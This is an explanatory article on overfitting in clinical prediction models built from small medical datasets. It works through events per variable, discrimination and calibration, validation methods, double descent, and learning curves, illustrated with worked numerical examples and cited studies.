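# Overfitting on small medical datasets and the choice of model

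## Prediction models in medicine and how they are judged

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or a scan, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a particular disease. Researchers build these models from the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. When there are few records and the model is flexible, it also fits chance patterns in those records that do not recur in other patients. Statisticians call this overfitting. An overfitted model performs well on the patients used to build it but worse on new patients, sometimes so much worse that using it would do harm.

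Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a disease is present now, and prognostic models estimate the chance of a later outcome. The prognostic model PREDICT, for example, estimates five-year survival for women with early breast cancer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) cites more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for covid-19. Very few models reach routine use, and the paper lists small samples and overfitting among the reasons.

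Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) define the task formally in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. A patient's predictor values are x, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Patients with the same x share some true probability π(x) of the event. A model is a function f(x, w), where w is a set of adjustable numbers. Fitting the model means choosing w so that the model's output matches the outcomes in the development data as closely as possible. The development data are the patient data researchers use to fit and tune the model.

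Even a perfect model makes errors under this set-up. Of 100 patients whose true risk is 20%, about 20 will have the event, and nothing in x separates them from the other 80. Collecting more patients does not reduce this error, but it does reduce the error that arises because w varies from one sample of the same population to another. That variation can be large when samples are small.

### Why the datasets are small

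Some diseases are so rare that no single hospital will ever see many cases. The essay on small datasets in *Perspectives on the Current and Future State of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection on medical genetics, notes that few experts are trained to label cases of genetic disease. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* names privacy and consent as the main barriers to sharing images between hospitals, each of which sees few patients. An expert must then mark the tumour on the scan, which is slow in three dimensions, and experts often disagree about where the edges lie. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification*, a study of Spanish children's medical reports, required detailed agreements with hospitals, and the researchers could not crowdsource the labelling to non-specialists. Prognostic studies also have to wait, sometimes for years, until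 enough patients have had the outcome.

The review *Clinical Prediction Models for Contact X‐Ray Brachytherapy in Managing Rectal Cancers* found a median of 229 patients per study. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) looked at 62 cancer studies from 2019 and found a median of 647. Some medical datasets are much larger. The study behind ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts deterioration in adults with covid-19, had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. But a researcher with a specific question at a single hospital usually has a few hundred records.

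### Thirty events among 300 patients

Suppose a hospital has records of 300 patients, 30 of whom had a serious complication after treatment. Each patient with the complication counts as an event, so the event rate is 10%. The researchers have 20 candidate predictors, each needing one coefficient that sets how strongly it affects the predicted risk. The events per variable (EPV) is the number of events divided by the number of candidate parameters, which are all the coefficients that the data may be used to estimate. Here the EPV is 30 / 20 = 1.5.

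That is low, though not unusual. *Prediction models for aspiration risk in stroke patients*, a review of 18 studies, found between 1.3 and 24.9 events per variable (EPV), with 3 to 35 candidate predictors. In the cancer studies, Dhiman and colleagues found a median EPV of 8 for regression models and 1.7 for ensembles, which combine many models into one, so the more flexible methods had fewer events per variable.

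*Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist known as CHARMS, counts as candidate predictors everything the researchers tried, including transformations of a predictor and interactions between predictors. A predictor with four categories adds three coefficients to the count. If the researchers in the example drop 15 of their 20 predictors because these looked weak in the data, the EPV remains 1.5, because the same 30 events were used to choose the other five. *Machine learning-based prediction model for bronchoalveolar lavage efficacy in severe pneumonia* had 144 training patients with 32 events, divided 32 by 5, and so allowed up to six variables in the final model. That calculation leaves out the variables removed during selection.

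Why count events rather than patients? Take one predictor, a blood marker, and ask how precisely the data can show the difference in its average level between patients with and without the event. If the marker has standard deviation σ in both groups, the standard error of that difference is

σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

where n₁ is the number of patients with the event and n₀ the number without. With 30 and 270 patients this comes to 0.19σ. Now add 2,700 more patients, none of whom has the event. The dataset is ten times larger and the standard error falls only to 0.18σ, because the term 1/30 has not moved. Had 60 of the original 300 patients had the event, the standard error would have been 0.14σ, with no extra patients at all.

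Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved a general version of this result for logistic regression. The theorem assumes that as the dataset grows, the event rate shrinks towards zero while the number of events keeps rising. The error in the estimated coefficients then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of events. With a fixed event rate, it would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. The theorem describes a limit, but the arithmetic above is already close to it at an event rate of 10%. If more than half of the patients had the event, those without it would be the scarce group. It is harder to say how many events are enough, and the old advice to have at least ten per variable is only a rough guide.

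### The kinds of model

Logistic regression is the standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀)).

The sum in the exponent is the logit of the risk, the natural logarithm of the odds, risk / (1 − risk). With 20 predictors, the model has 21 numbers to estimate. Penalised regression uses the same formula but adds a penalty for large coefficients during fitting, which pulls them towards zero. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients and keeps every predictor. The lasso penalises their absolute values and sets some of them to exactly zero, so it also selects predictors. The analyst has to choose the strength of the penalty, and choosing settings of this kind is called tuning.

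A decision tree splits the patients in two on one predictor, such as age above 70, then keeps splitting each group on whichever predictor best separates patients who had the event from those who did not. A new patient's predicted risk is the proportion of patients in their final group who had the event. A single tree is very sensitive to small changes in the data, so a random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of trees. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the patients, with only a random subset of the predictors considered at each split. Boosting instead adds trees in sequence, each usually small and fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Tree-based models are the most common machine learning method in prognostic clinical research, according to *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* (Mitsakakis, Liu and colleagues,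 2026).

A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed non-linear function to it, and the last layer gives the risk. A network with 20 inputs, a single layer of 50 units and one output has 1,101 adjustable numbers, against 21 for logistic regression on the same predictors. Convolutional networks, which are neural networks for images, slide small filters across the picture so that the same few weights can detect an edge or a spot wherever it appears. This sharing greatly reduces the number of weights, but the networks in common use for scans still have millions.

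### Ranking patients and getting the risks right

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), also known as the c-statistic. If every patient who had the event is paired with every patient who did not, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who had the event has the higher predicted risk, with ties counting half. The running example has 30 × 270 = 8,100 pairs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and an AUC of 1 means that the model orders every pair correctly.

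No fixed AUC separates good models from bad ones, because the highest achievable AUC depends on how risk is distributed in the population. In *Risk prediction for individual patients*, van Dalen (2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores gave the exact probability of each outcome, so no model could have done better. The AUC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when most people had risks near 0 or 1.

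The AUC depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then seem to need no major surgery. Calibration covers what the AUC misses: whether the predicted risks agree with the observed share of events. Two numbers summarise it, and both come from fitting a small logistic regression to the patients in the test. Let LP be the logit of the model's predicted risk. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, give the definitions:

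- The calibration intercept is a in logit P(y = 1) = a + LP. Its ideal value is 0. A negative value means that the predicted risks are too high on average, and a positive value that they are too low.
- The calibration slope is b in logit P(y = 1) = a′ + b × LP. Its ideal value is 1. Below 1, the risks are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. Above 1, they are bunched too closely together.

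A model can rank patients well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. In an invented example, 300 patients fall into three groups of 100, with 2, 7 and 21 events, and three models each predict one risk per group.

| | Observed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group (100 patients) | 2% | 2% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Middle group (100 patients) | 7% | 7% | 23% | 3% |
| High-risk group (100 patients) | 21% | 21% | 52% | 27% |
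| AUC | | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Calibration intercept | | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three models rank the groups in the same order, so they have the same AUC. Model B makes everyone's odds four times too high and predicts 82 events where 30 occurred. Model C predicts the correct total but spreads the risks too widely, giving the low-risk group a risk of 0.2%, a tenth of the true figure. Overfitting typically produces errors like model C's.

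Errors like those of model B change who gets treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients from the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* found that three current cardiovascular models had similar AUCs, from 0.68 to 0.75, and also tended to overestimate risk.

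### Testing on old patients and new ones

All these measures depend on which patients the researchers use for the test. The easiest choice is the development data, which gives the apparent performance. This overestimates how well the model predicts, because the model was fitted to those same patients. Optimism is the difference between apparent performance and performance on new patients from the same population. Collins and colleagues demonstrated it with 20,207 trauma patients from the CRASH-2 trial. They predicted death within 28 days from 14 predictors, ten of which were pure noise. A model fitted to all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. When they refitted it on small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was much too high on average.

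Internal validation uses existing data to estimate how well a model will perform in new patients from the same population. The simplest method is a split sample, in which the model is developed on a random portion of the patients and tested on the rest. In the running example, a 70:30 split leaves about 21 events for development and nine for testing, which makes the model worse and the estimate of its performance imprecise. Collins and colleagues advise against splitting datasets of this size.

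Cross-validation makes better use of the patients. The researchers divide them into equal groups, commonly five or ten, develop a model on all the groups but one, and test it on the group left out. They repeat this until they have tested on every group once, then average the results. With five groups, the researchers in the example develop each model on 240 patients and test it on 60, about six of whom had the event. They still develop the final model on all 300. Researchers also use cross-validation for tuning, by trying several settings and keeping the one with the best average. That average is no longer a fair test because they used it to choose the setting, so the tuned model needs a separate evaluation.

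The bootstrap estimates the optimism directly. Researchers draw 300 patients at random from the original 300, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They build a model on this resample and measure its AUC on both the resample and the original 300. The first AUC minus the second is one estimate of the optimism. Collins and colleagues recommend repeating this at least 500 times. Researchers then subtract the average difference from the apparent AUC, so an apparent AUC of 0.88 and an average difference of 0.14 give a corrected AUC of 0.74. In the CRASH-2 experiment, this method came closer to the true value than the split sample did. Like cross-validation, it works only if researchers repeat every step that used the data, including the selection of predictors, in each round.

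The calibration slope matters more than the intercept in internal validation, because a model's average predicted risk will match the event rate of the population that supplied the data. The intercept becomes important in external validation, which tests a finished model on patients from another place or time. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, explain that internal validation checks for overfitting, while external validation checks whether the model works in other settings. For example, the ovarian tumour model ADNEX was developed on data from 5,909 patients, so overfitting was a small concern. When Van Calster and colleagues tested it in 894 women recruited later, the AUC of 0.91 and slope of 0.93 were both good, but the intercept was 0.81, and there were 23% more cancers than the model had predicted.

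## How a flexible model fits noise

Overfitting starts with chance variation in outcomes. Suppose that none of the 20 predictors in the running example is related to the complication. The 30 patients who had it will still differ from the other 270 in average age, sodium level and heart rate, because any 30 patients would. For each predictor, the difference has a standard error of 0.19σ, and the largest of 20 chance differences is typically a little over twice that, about 0.4σ. If the predictors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The fitting procedure gives these differences weight because it has no way to tell from the data that they are due to chance.

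Logistic regression can only add such chance patterns together, while a tree or a neural network can also combine them. For example, four of the five patients over 70 with low sodium and a fast pulse might have had the complication by chance. A more flexible model can represent more such combinations, and among many thousands of them, some will closely match the 30 events by luck. Each one that enters the model lowers the training error (the error on the development data) and tends to raise the error on new patients.

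### Bias and variance in least squares

Ordinary linear regression, fitted by least squares, is simple enough to work out exactly. Let the outcome be a continuous measurement such as a change in blood pressure. It equals a weighted sum of p predictors plus noise with variance 1, and the predictors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. Measure error as the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. The expected error on a new patient then has three parts:

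error on new patients = noise + bias² + variance.

The noise here is 1. Bias is the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction over many possible development samples. Variance measures how widely the predictions from different samples scatter around that average.

Least squares has no bias if the model includes every predictor that matters, so only the variance remains to be found. Let X be the table of predictors, with n rows for the patients and p columns, and let ε be the list of their n noise values. The estimated coefficients miss the true ones by (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε, and these misses have covariance matrix (XᵀX)⁻¹. A new patient's predictors are independent with variance 1, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix. Averaged over all possible tables X, the sum is p/(n − p − 1), which gives

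error on new patients = 1 + p/(n − p − 1).

A model with p free coefficients, fitted to n patients, reproduces a share p/n of the noise, so its average training error is 1 − p/n in units of the noise variance. With 100 patients and 20 predictors, the fit reproduces a fifth of the noise. The training error is 0.80, and the error on new patients is 1 + 20/79 = 1.25. With 90 predictors, the training error drops to 0.10, but the error on new patients rises to 1 + 90/9 = 11. The larger model therefore has one eighth of the smaller model's training error but almost nine times its error on new patients.

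Leaving predictors out causes bias. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019) give a formula in which the signal in the omitted predictors adds to the noise. Suppose that five predictors matter, that each contributes 0.2 to the variance of the outcome, and that noise contributes another 1. With 100 patients, predicting the mean for everyone gives an error of 2.00. A model with three of the five predictors has an error of 1.44, and a model with all five has 1.05. Adding useless predictors raises the error again, to 1.25 at 20 predictors and 2.02 at 50, which is slightly worse than predicting the mean.

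Most medical outcomes are harder to predict than this one. In the three equal groups of patients described earlier, the true risks of 2%, 7% and 21% have a variance of 0.0065, while the chance in the yes-or-no outcomes has a variance of 0.084, so the signal is only 0.08 times the noise. By the formula, with 300 patients and 20 predictors, the predictors could lower the error by at most 0.08 times the noise variance. Sampling error would add back 20/279 = 0.07 times the noise variance, or about nine-tenths of that gain. The calculation is rough, since yes-or-no outcomes do not have normally distributed noise, but it explains why the predictors can improve predictions so little at an EPV of 1.5.

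### More predictors than patients

The least-squares error becomes infinite when the number of predictors comes within one of the number of patients. Beyond that point, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the development data perfectly, and the analyst needs a rule for choosing among them. A common rule takes the set with the smallest sum of squares, known as the smallest-norm fit. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, arrives at the same fit in linear regression if it starts from zero. For models that include every relevant predictor, Belkin and colleagues prove that the error is then

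S × (1 − n/p) + 1 + n/(p − n − 1),

where S is the total signal and the noise variance is still 1. The table continues the example with 100 patients, starting from the five predictors that matter and adding useless ones.

| Predictors in the model | Training error | Error on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the mean) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
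| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 |
| 99 to 101 | 0.01 or less | infinite |
| 110 | 0 | 12.20 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.01 |

As predictors are added, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. At exactly 100 predictors, only one set of coefficients fits every noisy outcome, and it usually includes some very large values. With 1,000 predictors, many sets fit, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise over 1,000 tiny coefficients whose effects largely cancel out in a new patient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that double descent is compatible with the split of error into bias and variance, because the variance rises sharply near the peak and shrinks after it.

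Overfitting is called benign when a model reproduces the noise in its training data and still predicts well. The model in the last row of the table reproduces the noise but predicts poorly. Fitting the noise adds only 0.11 to its error on new patients, but the rule that spreads out the noise also spreads out the signal, so the model misses 0.90 of the 1.00 of available signal. Its total error is 2.01, no better than the 2.00 from predicting the mean, while a model given only the five predictors that matter reaches 1.05. The large model's predictions have a correlation of about 0.15 with new outcomes, compared with 0.69 for the five-predictor model.

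The error can fall lower in a second descent, but only if the signal is strong. If D is the number of available predictors, Belkin and colleagues' result implies that a model fitted on all of them predicts better than the mean only when the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1). This threshold is 1.11 in this example and is always above 1. A ratio of 0.08, as in the three risk groups, is far too low however many predictors the researchers collect. Belkin and colleagues used a ratio of 25 in their illustration. Even then, when they added predictors in order of importance, the best model had fewer predictors than observations.

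Structure among the predictors also matters. According to theory reviewed in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026), the signal must lie along the few directions in which the predictors vary most. Independent predictors have no such directions. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) work through an example that does have them, fitting a smooth curve to noisy points with polynomials of rising degree, scaled so that high-degree terms need large coefficients. In the smallest-norm fit, the low-degree terms capture the curve and the high-degree terms mainly absorb the leftover noise.

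*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) finds that ridge regression with the best penalty has a lower error than the smallest-norm fit, which fits the noise exactly. In the example with 1,000 predictors, its error is about 1.95. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that double descent should not appear under suitable penalties or early stopping, and that studies of large language models generally do not find it. Double descent is no reason for a hospital with 300 patients to add predictors.

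### How neural networks come to fit a small dataset

As Wilson (2025) recounts in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Zhang and colleagues trained convolutional networks in 2016 on images with randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the random labels, although the same kind of network predicted well on new images when the labels were real. This puzzled many researchers, because the best-known theories of the time evaluated models by their capacity to fit noise. Wilson reproduces the effect with two much simpler models, a 150th-order polynomial and a Gaussian process, which is a flexible regression method that assumes similar outcomes for similar cases.

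The experiment is a warning about small medical datasets. The small network described earlier has 1,101 weights for 300 patients, enough to reproduce almost any assignment of 30 events to those patients, including a random one. A training error of zero is therefore no evidence that the network has fitted anything other than noise.

Memorised noise harms some methods more than others. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five methods on 4,096 examples. One feature carried the signal, 16 others were irrelevant, and about 15% of the labels were flipped at random. All five methods reproduced nearly every label, including the wrong ones, and had the same training error of 0.001. On new examples, a single fully grown tree made 13.1 percentage points more errors than the best possible classifier, gradient boosting made 6.4 points more, and a random forest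 made 0.5 points more. A forest also memorises wrong labels, but averaging over its trees keeps any one label from having much effect on other predictions. Nikolaou calls the memorised noise "stored" and the part that reaches predictions for new cases "expressed". Expressed noise is measured by how much a prediction varies when the method is trained on a fresh sample. The test was easier than most medical problems because it had thousands of examples and one feature that predicted the label 85% of the time.

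How much a neural network overfits also depends on how long it is trained. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the training error. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed this process for networks with one hidden layer, on data that contained one real pattern plus noise. At first the network learns the pattern, and its errors on training data and new data fall together. The error on new data then changes little for a long period, until the weights grow large enough to reproduce the noise. At that point the training error goes to zero, the error on new data rises, and the network loses the pattern. This last phase begins later in wider networks. The analysis assumes very large samples and networks and uses approximations from statistical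 physics, so it is an open question how long a network could train on data from 300 patients before it began to fit the noise.

Early stopping is meant to end training before the model fits too much of the noise. The analyst sets aside some development patients, checks the error on them during training, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error. When a model has more parameters than patients, it can usually separate those with the event from those without it perfectly. Scaling up all the coefficients then always improves the fit, so they grow without limit as training continues, and the predicted risks approach 0 and 1. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that training to the end leaves a calibration error that does not vanish, whereas stopping at the right moment gives risks that approach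 the true ones as the sample grows.

In their proof, the right time to stop training depends on the true coefficients, which nobody knows. In the running example, setting aside a fifth of the patients leaves about six events for choosing that time and only 24 for training. A difference of one or two events could move the stopping point a long way.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which penalises large weights much as ridge regression does. It is closely related to early stopping. For a broad class of problems that includes logistic regression, Wu and colleagues match each stopping time with a penalty on squared coefficients. The coefficients from early stopping and those from the matching penalty point in directions no more than 45 degrees apart, and their overall sizes differ by a factor of at most 3.4. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at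 each step, often half of them. This makes it harder for the network to learn patterns that depend on one exact combination of units, and so harder to memorise single patients. All these methods reduce variance but add some bias, and the analyst has to choose their settings using the same few events.

### When a preference for simple solutions helps

Wilson argues that a model can safely be flexible enough to represent almost anything, provided it is biased towards simple solutions among those that fit the data about equally well. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on what the model can represent. One example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a straight line, and higher-order terms contribute only when the data can't be fitted well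 without them. Across three problems and a range of sample sizes, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

The argument also has a formal version. Let K be the number of bits needed to write down the fitted model, in a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate on new cases ≤ training error rate + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

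The formula does not contain the number of parameters, so a huge network can have a good guarantee if it compresses to a small file and n is large. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters, trained on the image collection CIFAR-10, for which such a bound guarantees an error rate of at most 16.6% with 95% confidence.

With 300 patients the formula guarantees almost nothing. Set δ to 0.05, and suppose that the network with 1,101 weights compresses to one bit per weight, which is generous. The square root is then 1.13, so the guarantee is an error rate of no more than 113%. For logistic regression with 21 coefficients of eight bits each, the square root is 0.45. The network would need 50,000 patients to bring its own figure down to 0.09. In the running example, a rule that predicts "no complication" for everyone is wrong in only 10% of patients. To guarantee a lower error rate with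 300 patients, a model would need a perfect fit and a description of about four bits, which means choosing it from some 20 models written down in advance. This does not prove that a flexible model will fail on a dataset of this size, only that Wilson's theorem cannot guarantee that it will work.

How well the model predicts then depends on whether its bias toward simplicity is the right kind for the problem. The smallest-norm fit with 1,000 predictors favored many small coefficients, but the true model had five larger ones, and the fit missed most of the signal. The lasso, which favors few predictors, would have suited that problem better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the usual bias of neural networks, which comes largely from the fixed function that each unit applies. On images, the standard function was close to the best they could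 find. On 16 tabular datasets, standard networks generally did worse than decision trees, and replacing that function with one that allowed more abrupt changes closed the gap. The size of the benefit varied, and a simple function remained best for some of the datasets.

The 16 tables were not medical, and Teney and colleagues did not choose them for weak signals. Their remedy would probably make predictions worse with only a few hundred patients, because abrupt functions can fit chance patterns more easily. Their results do show that a preference that works for images need not work for tables. Wilson's principle still applies to small datasets. Penalised logistic regression follows it, and Wilson notes that Gaussian processes, which are more flexible than most networks, often perform best relative to other methods when data are few. But 30 events can correct a mistaken preference only slightly,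 so much of the finished model reflects the analyst's initial assumptions.

### Extreme and unstable risks

The least-squares version of the running example shows roughly how much overfitting exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. The real signal has a variance of 0.08 and errors in the coefficients add 0.07, so the variance of the predictions is almost twice what it should be. The slope of new outcomes on predictions is then 0.08/0.15, or about 0.5, the same calibration slope as model C in the earlier example. A patient predicted to be four percentage points above the average risk is, on average, only two points above it. The problem is much worse in a model that separates the development patients perfectly, where some patients get risks close to 0% or 100% based on a handful of similar patients.

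Another symptom of overfitting is that the model would have given the same person a different risk if it had been fitted to a different sample of patients. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured this instability for a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium, for testing and generated a large synthetic population from the records of 1,022 others. They then drew 100 samples of 400 patients from this population, fitted the same logistic regression to each, and compared the 100 risks that each test patient received. The model had ten parameters and the event rate was 37%, so each sample had about 15 events per parameter, ten times as many as the running example.

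They then varied choices that normally stay hidden in a single study: the kind of model, how they measured tumour size and handled missing values, and whether the data came from hospitals in Leuven, Rome or Malmö. This produced 59,400 models for each sample size. In the table, the range is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of a patient's estimated risks, averaged over the 100 patients. A changed decision means that a model puts a patient on the opposite side of a 10% risk threshold from most of the other models.

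| Patients in each sample | AUC (same model refitted) | Range (same model refitted) | Changed decisions (same model refitted) | Range (all choices varied) | Changed decisions (all choices varied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2% | 0.41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% | 0.39 | 11% |

The AUC barely changes between the rows, so it gives no sign that the risks estimated for individual patients were unstable. At 400 patients, the range of estimates for one person was 0.65, wide enough to include both a clearly reassuring risk and one that would strongly support surgery. Tree-based models were less stable than logistic regression and gained less from extra patients. More data removed most of the instability that came from refitting the same model, the part that overfitting explains. It did little to reduce the disagreement between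 models built in different ways or in different hospitals. Barreñada and colleagues point out that a model can improve decisions across a population even when its estimates for individuals are this uncertain. With a rarer event the ranges would be narrower, but decisions could still change if the threshold fell within them.

Researchers can check their own data for this sign of overfitting by refitting the model on bootstrap samples and comparing each patient's predicted risks. With 300 patients and 1.5 events per variable, they should expect those risks to differ considerably between refits, even with plain logistic regression.

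Linear methods can overfit completely. Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, used brain scans and cognitive tests from 40,514 people in the UK Biobank, a research database. They applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of brain measures and the weighted sum of test scores that correlate most strongly. To limit overfitting, they first condensed 162 brain measures into 20 components and 43 test measures into another 20. When they fitted the method to 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in those people and −0.03 in the half of the cohort kept for testing.

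The number of components relative to the number of people mostly explains the perfect score. The researchers had removed the effects of 18 confounding variables, such as sex, height and blood pressure, from both sets of measures. That leaves about 31 independent directions in which 50 people can differ. Two sets of 20 components cannot fit into 31 directions without overlapping, so some weighted sum of one set will correlate perfectly with a weighted sum of the other, whatever the data contain.

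As the samples grew, the training correlation fell and the test correlation rose. The test correlation was indistinguishable from zero in samples of fewer than 213 people, and it did not exceed what the method produced on shuffled data until the sample reached 487. The training and test correlations were close only with more than 1,000 people, and at the largest sample, 20,257 people, the test correlation was 0.33. At 487 people, the test correlation was higher among those with a history of psychoactive substance use (0.24) than among healthy participants (0.15). Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the median functional MRI study published in 2023 had about 30 participants.

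## How much data different kinds of model need

In the UK Biobank study of brain scans and cognitive tests, the correlation in new people rose as the training sample grew. A learning curve plots this kind of relationship, between the size of the development data and performance on new patients. To draw one, researchers set aside some patients for testing, develop the model on larger and larger parts of the remaining data, and test each version on the patients set aside. Most curves rise steeply at first and then flatten towards a plateau. The height of the plateau and the amount of data needed to get near it both depend on the kind of model.

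John, Kors and colleagues (2020), in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?*, drew 227 learning curves from three databases of US health insurance claims. They predicted 81 outcomes, such as stroke and dementia, in people with depression or high blood pressure, and fitted a power law to each curve:

AUC = (1 − a) − b × x^(−c).

Here x is the number of events in the development data, and 1 − a is the plateau, the AUC that unlimited data would give. The last term is the shortfall from the plateau; b scales it, and c sets how quickly it shrinks as x grows. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many events if c is 0.5 and twice as many if c is 1.

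In the least-squares formula, sampling adds p/(n − p − 1) to the error on new patients. When patients greatly outnumber predictors, this is close to p/n, a power law in the number of patients with c equal to 1 and b equal to the number of coefficients. A model with ten times as many coefficients therefore needs about ten times as many patients to get equally close to its own plateau.

The power law fitted the insurance data well. At 1,000 events, the middle half of the measured AUCs lay within 0.002 of the fitted curves. Most of the gain in AUC came at small sample sizes. In the typical problem, John and colleagues could discard 78.5% of the data and lose only 0.02 of AUC, but they could discard only 9.5% and stay within 0.001 of the best AUC. Some curves were still rising at the full sample size.

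All 17,248 models behind these curves were lasso regressions with 60,000 to 95,000 candidate predictors. The typical EPV on the full data was between 0.04 and 0.2, far below that of the running example, yet the median AUC was 0.74. The lasso drops nearly all of its candidates, and with thousands of events it can usually find enough useful ones. The EPV is therefore a poor guide to how much data a heavily penalised model needs. But John and colleagues measured only the AUC, so their curves do not show how many events are needed to estimate the risks accurately.

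### Extending a curve beyond the data

A fitted power law can also predict how well a model would perform with data from more patients. *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery*, for example, describes learning curves from 20 to 700 patients, extrapolated to 2,000. But the method needs a substantial amount of data to begin with, according to *Lessons and tips for designing a machine learning study using EHR data*.

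For example, two power laws can both give an AUC of 0.60 at 25 events and 0.70 at 100, even though one levels off at 0.80 and the other at 0.75. Between 25 and 100 events, they never differ by more than 0.005. An AUC of 0.7 measured on 30 patients with the event and 270 without it has a standard error of about 0.05, ten times that difference, so the hospital with 300 patients could not tell which curve it was on. John and colleagues started their curves at 100 events, and even there the measured AUCs varied more than anywhere else on the curves.

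### Why the curves of two models can cross

A flexible model usually has less bias and more variance than a simple one, so it performs worse with few patients but levels off at a higher performance as patients are added. Their learning curves then cross, and for least squares a simple formula gives the crossing point.

Suppose that the separate effects of the 20 predictors contribute 0.06 to the variance of the outcome, and that interactions between pairs of predictors contribute another 0.02. The noise variance is 1, so the total signal is 0.08 times the noise, as in the three risk groups. A small model has 20 coefficients and leaves the interactions out, where they act as extra noise. A large model adds a coefficient for each of the 190 possible pairs, which makes 210. If the pairs behave like independent predictors, which is only roughly true, the errors on new patients are

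small model: 1.02 × (1 + 20/(n − 21)),

large model: 1 + 210/(n − 211).

| Patients | Small model (20 coefficients) | Large model (210 coefficients) | Predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.093 | 3.360 | 1.080 |
| 1,000 | 1.041 | 1.266 | 1.080 |
| 3,000 | 1.027 | 1.075 | 1.080 |
| 10,000 | 1.022 | 1.021 | 1.080 |
| 50,000 | 1.020 | 1.004 | 1.080 |

The curves cross at about 9,700 patients. In general, if the small model has p coefficients, the large one has q, and the small one misses a signal of s, the crossing comes at

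n = (q − p)/s + q + 1.

The large model needs more patients to catch up with the small one when the interactions that the small model leaves out contribute less. If they contributed 0.01 instead of 0.02, it would need about 19,200 patients, and if they contributed nothing, it would never catch up. With 300 patients, neither model does better than predicting the mean. A well-chosen penalty would lower the large model's error in small samples, so it would catch up with fewer patients. How many fewer depends on how well the penalty suits the real pattern.

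### A simulation with five kinds of model

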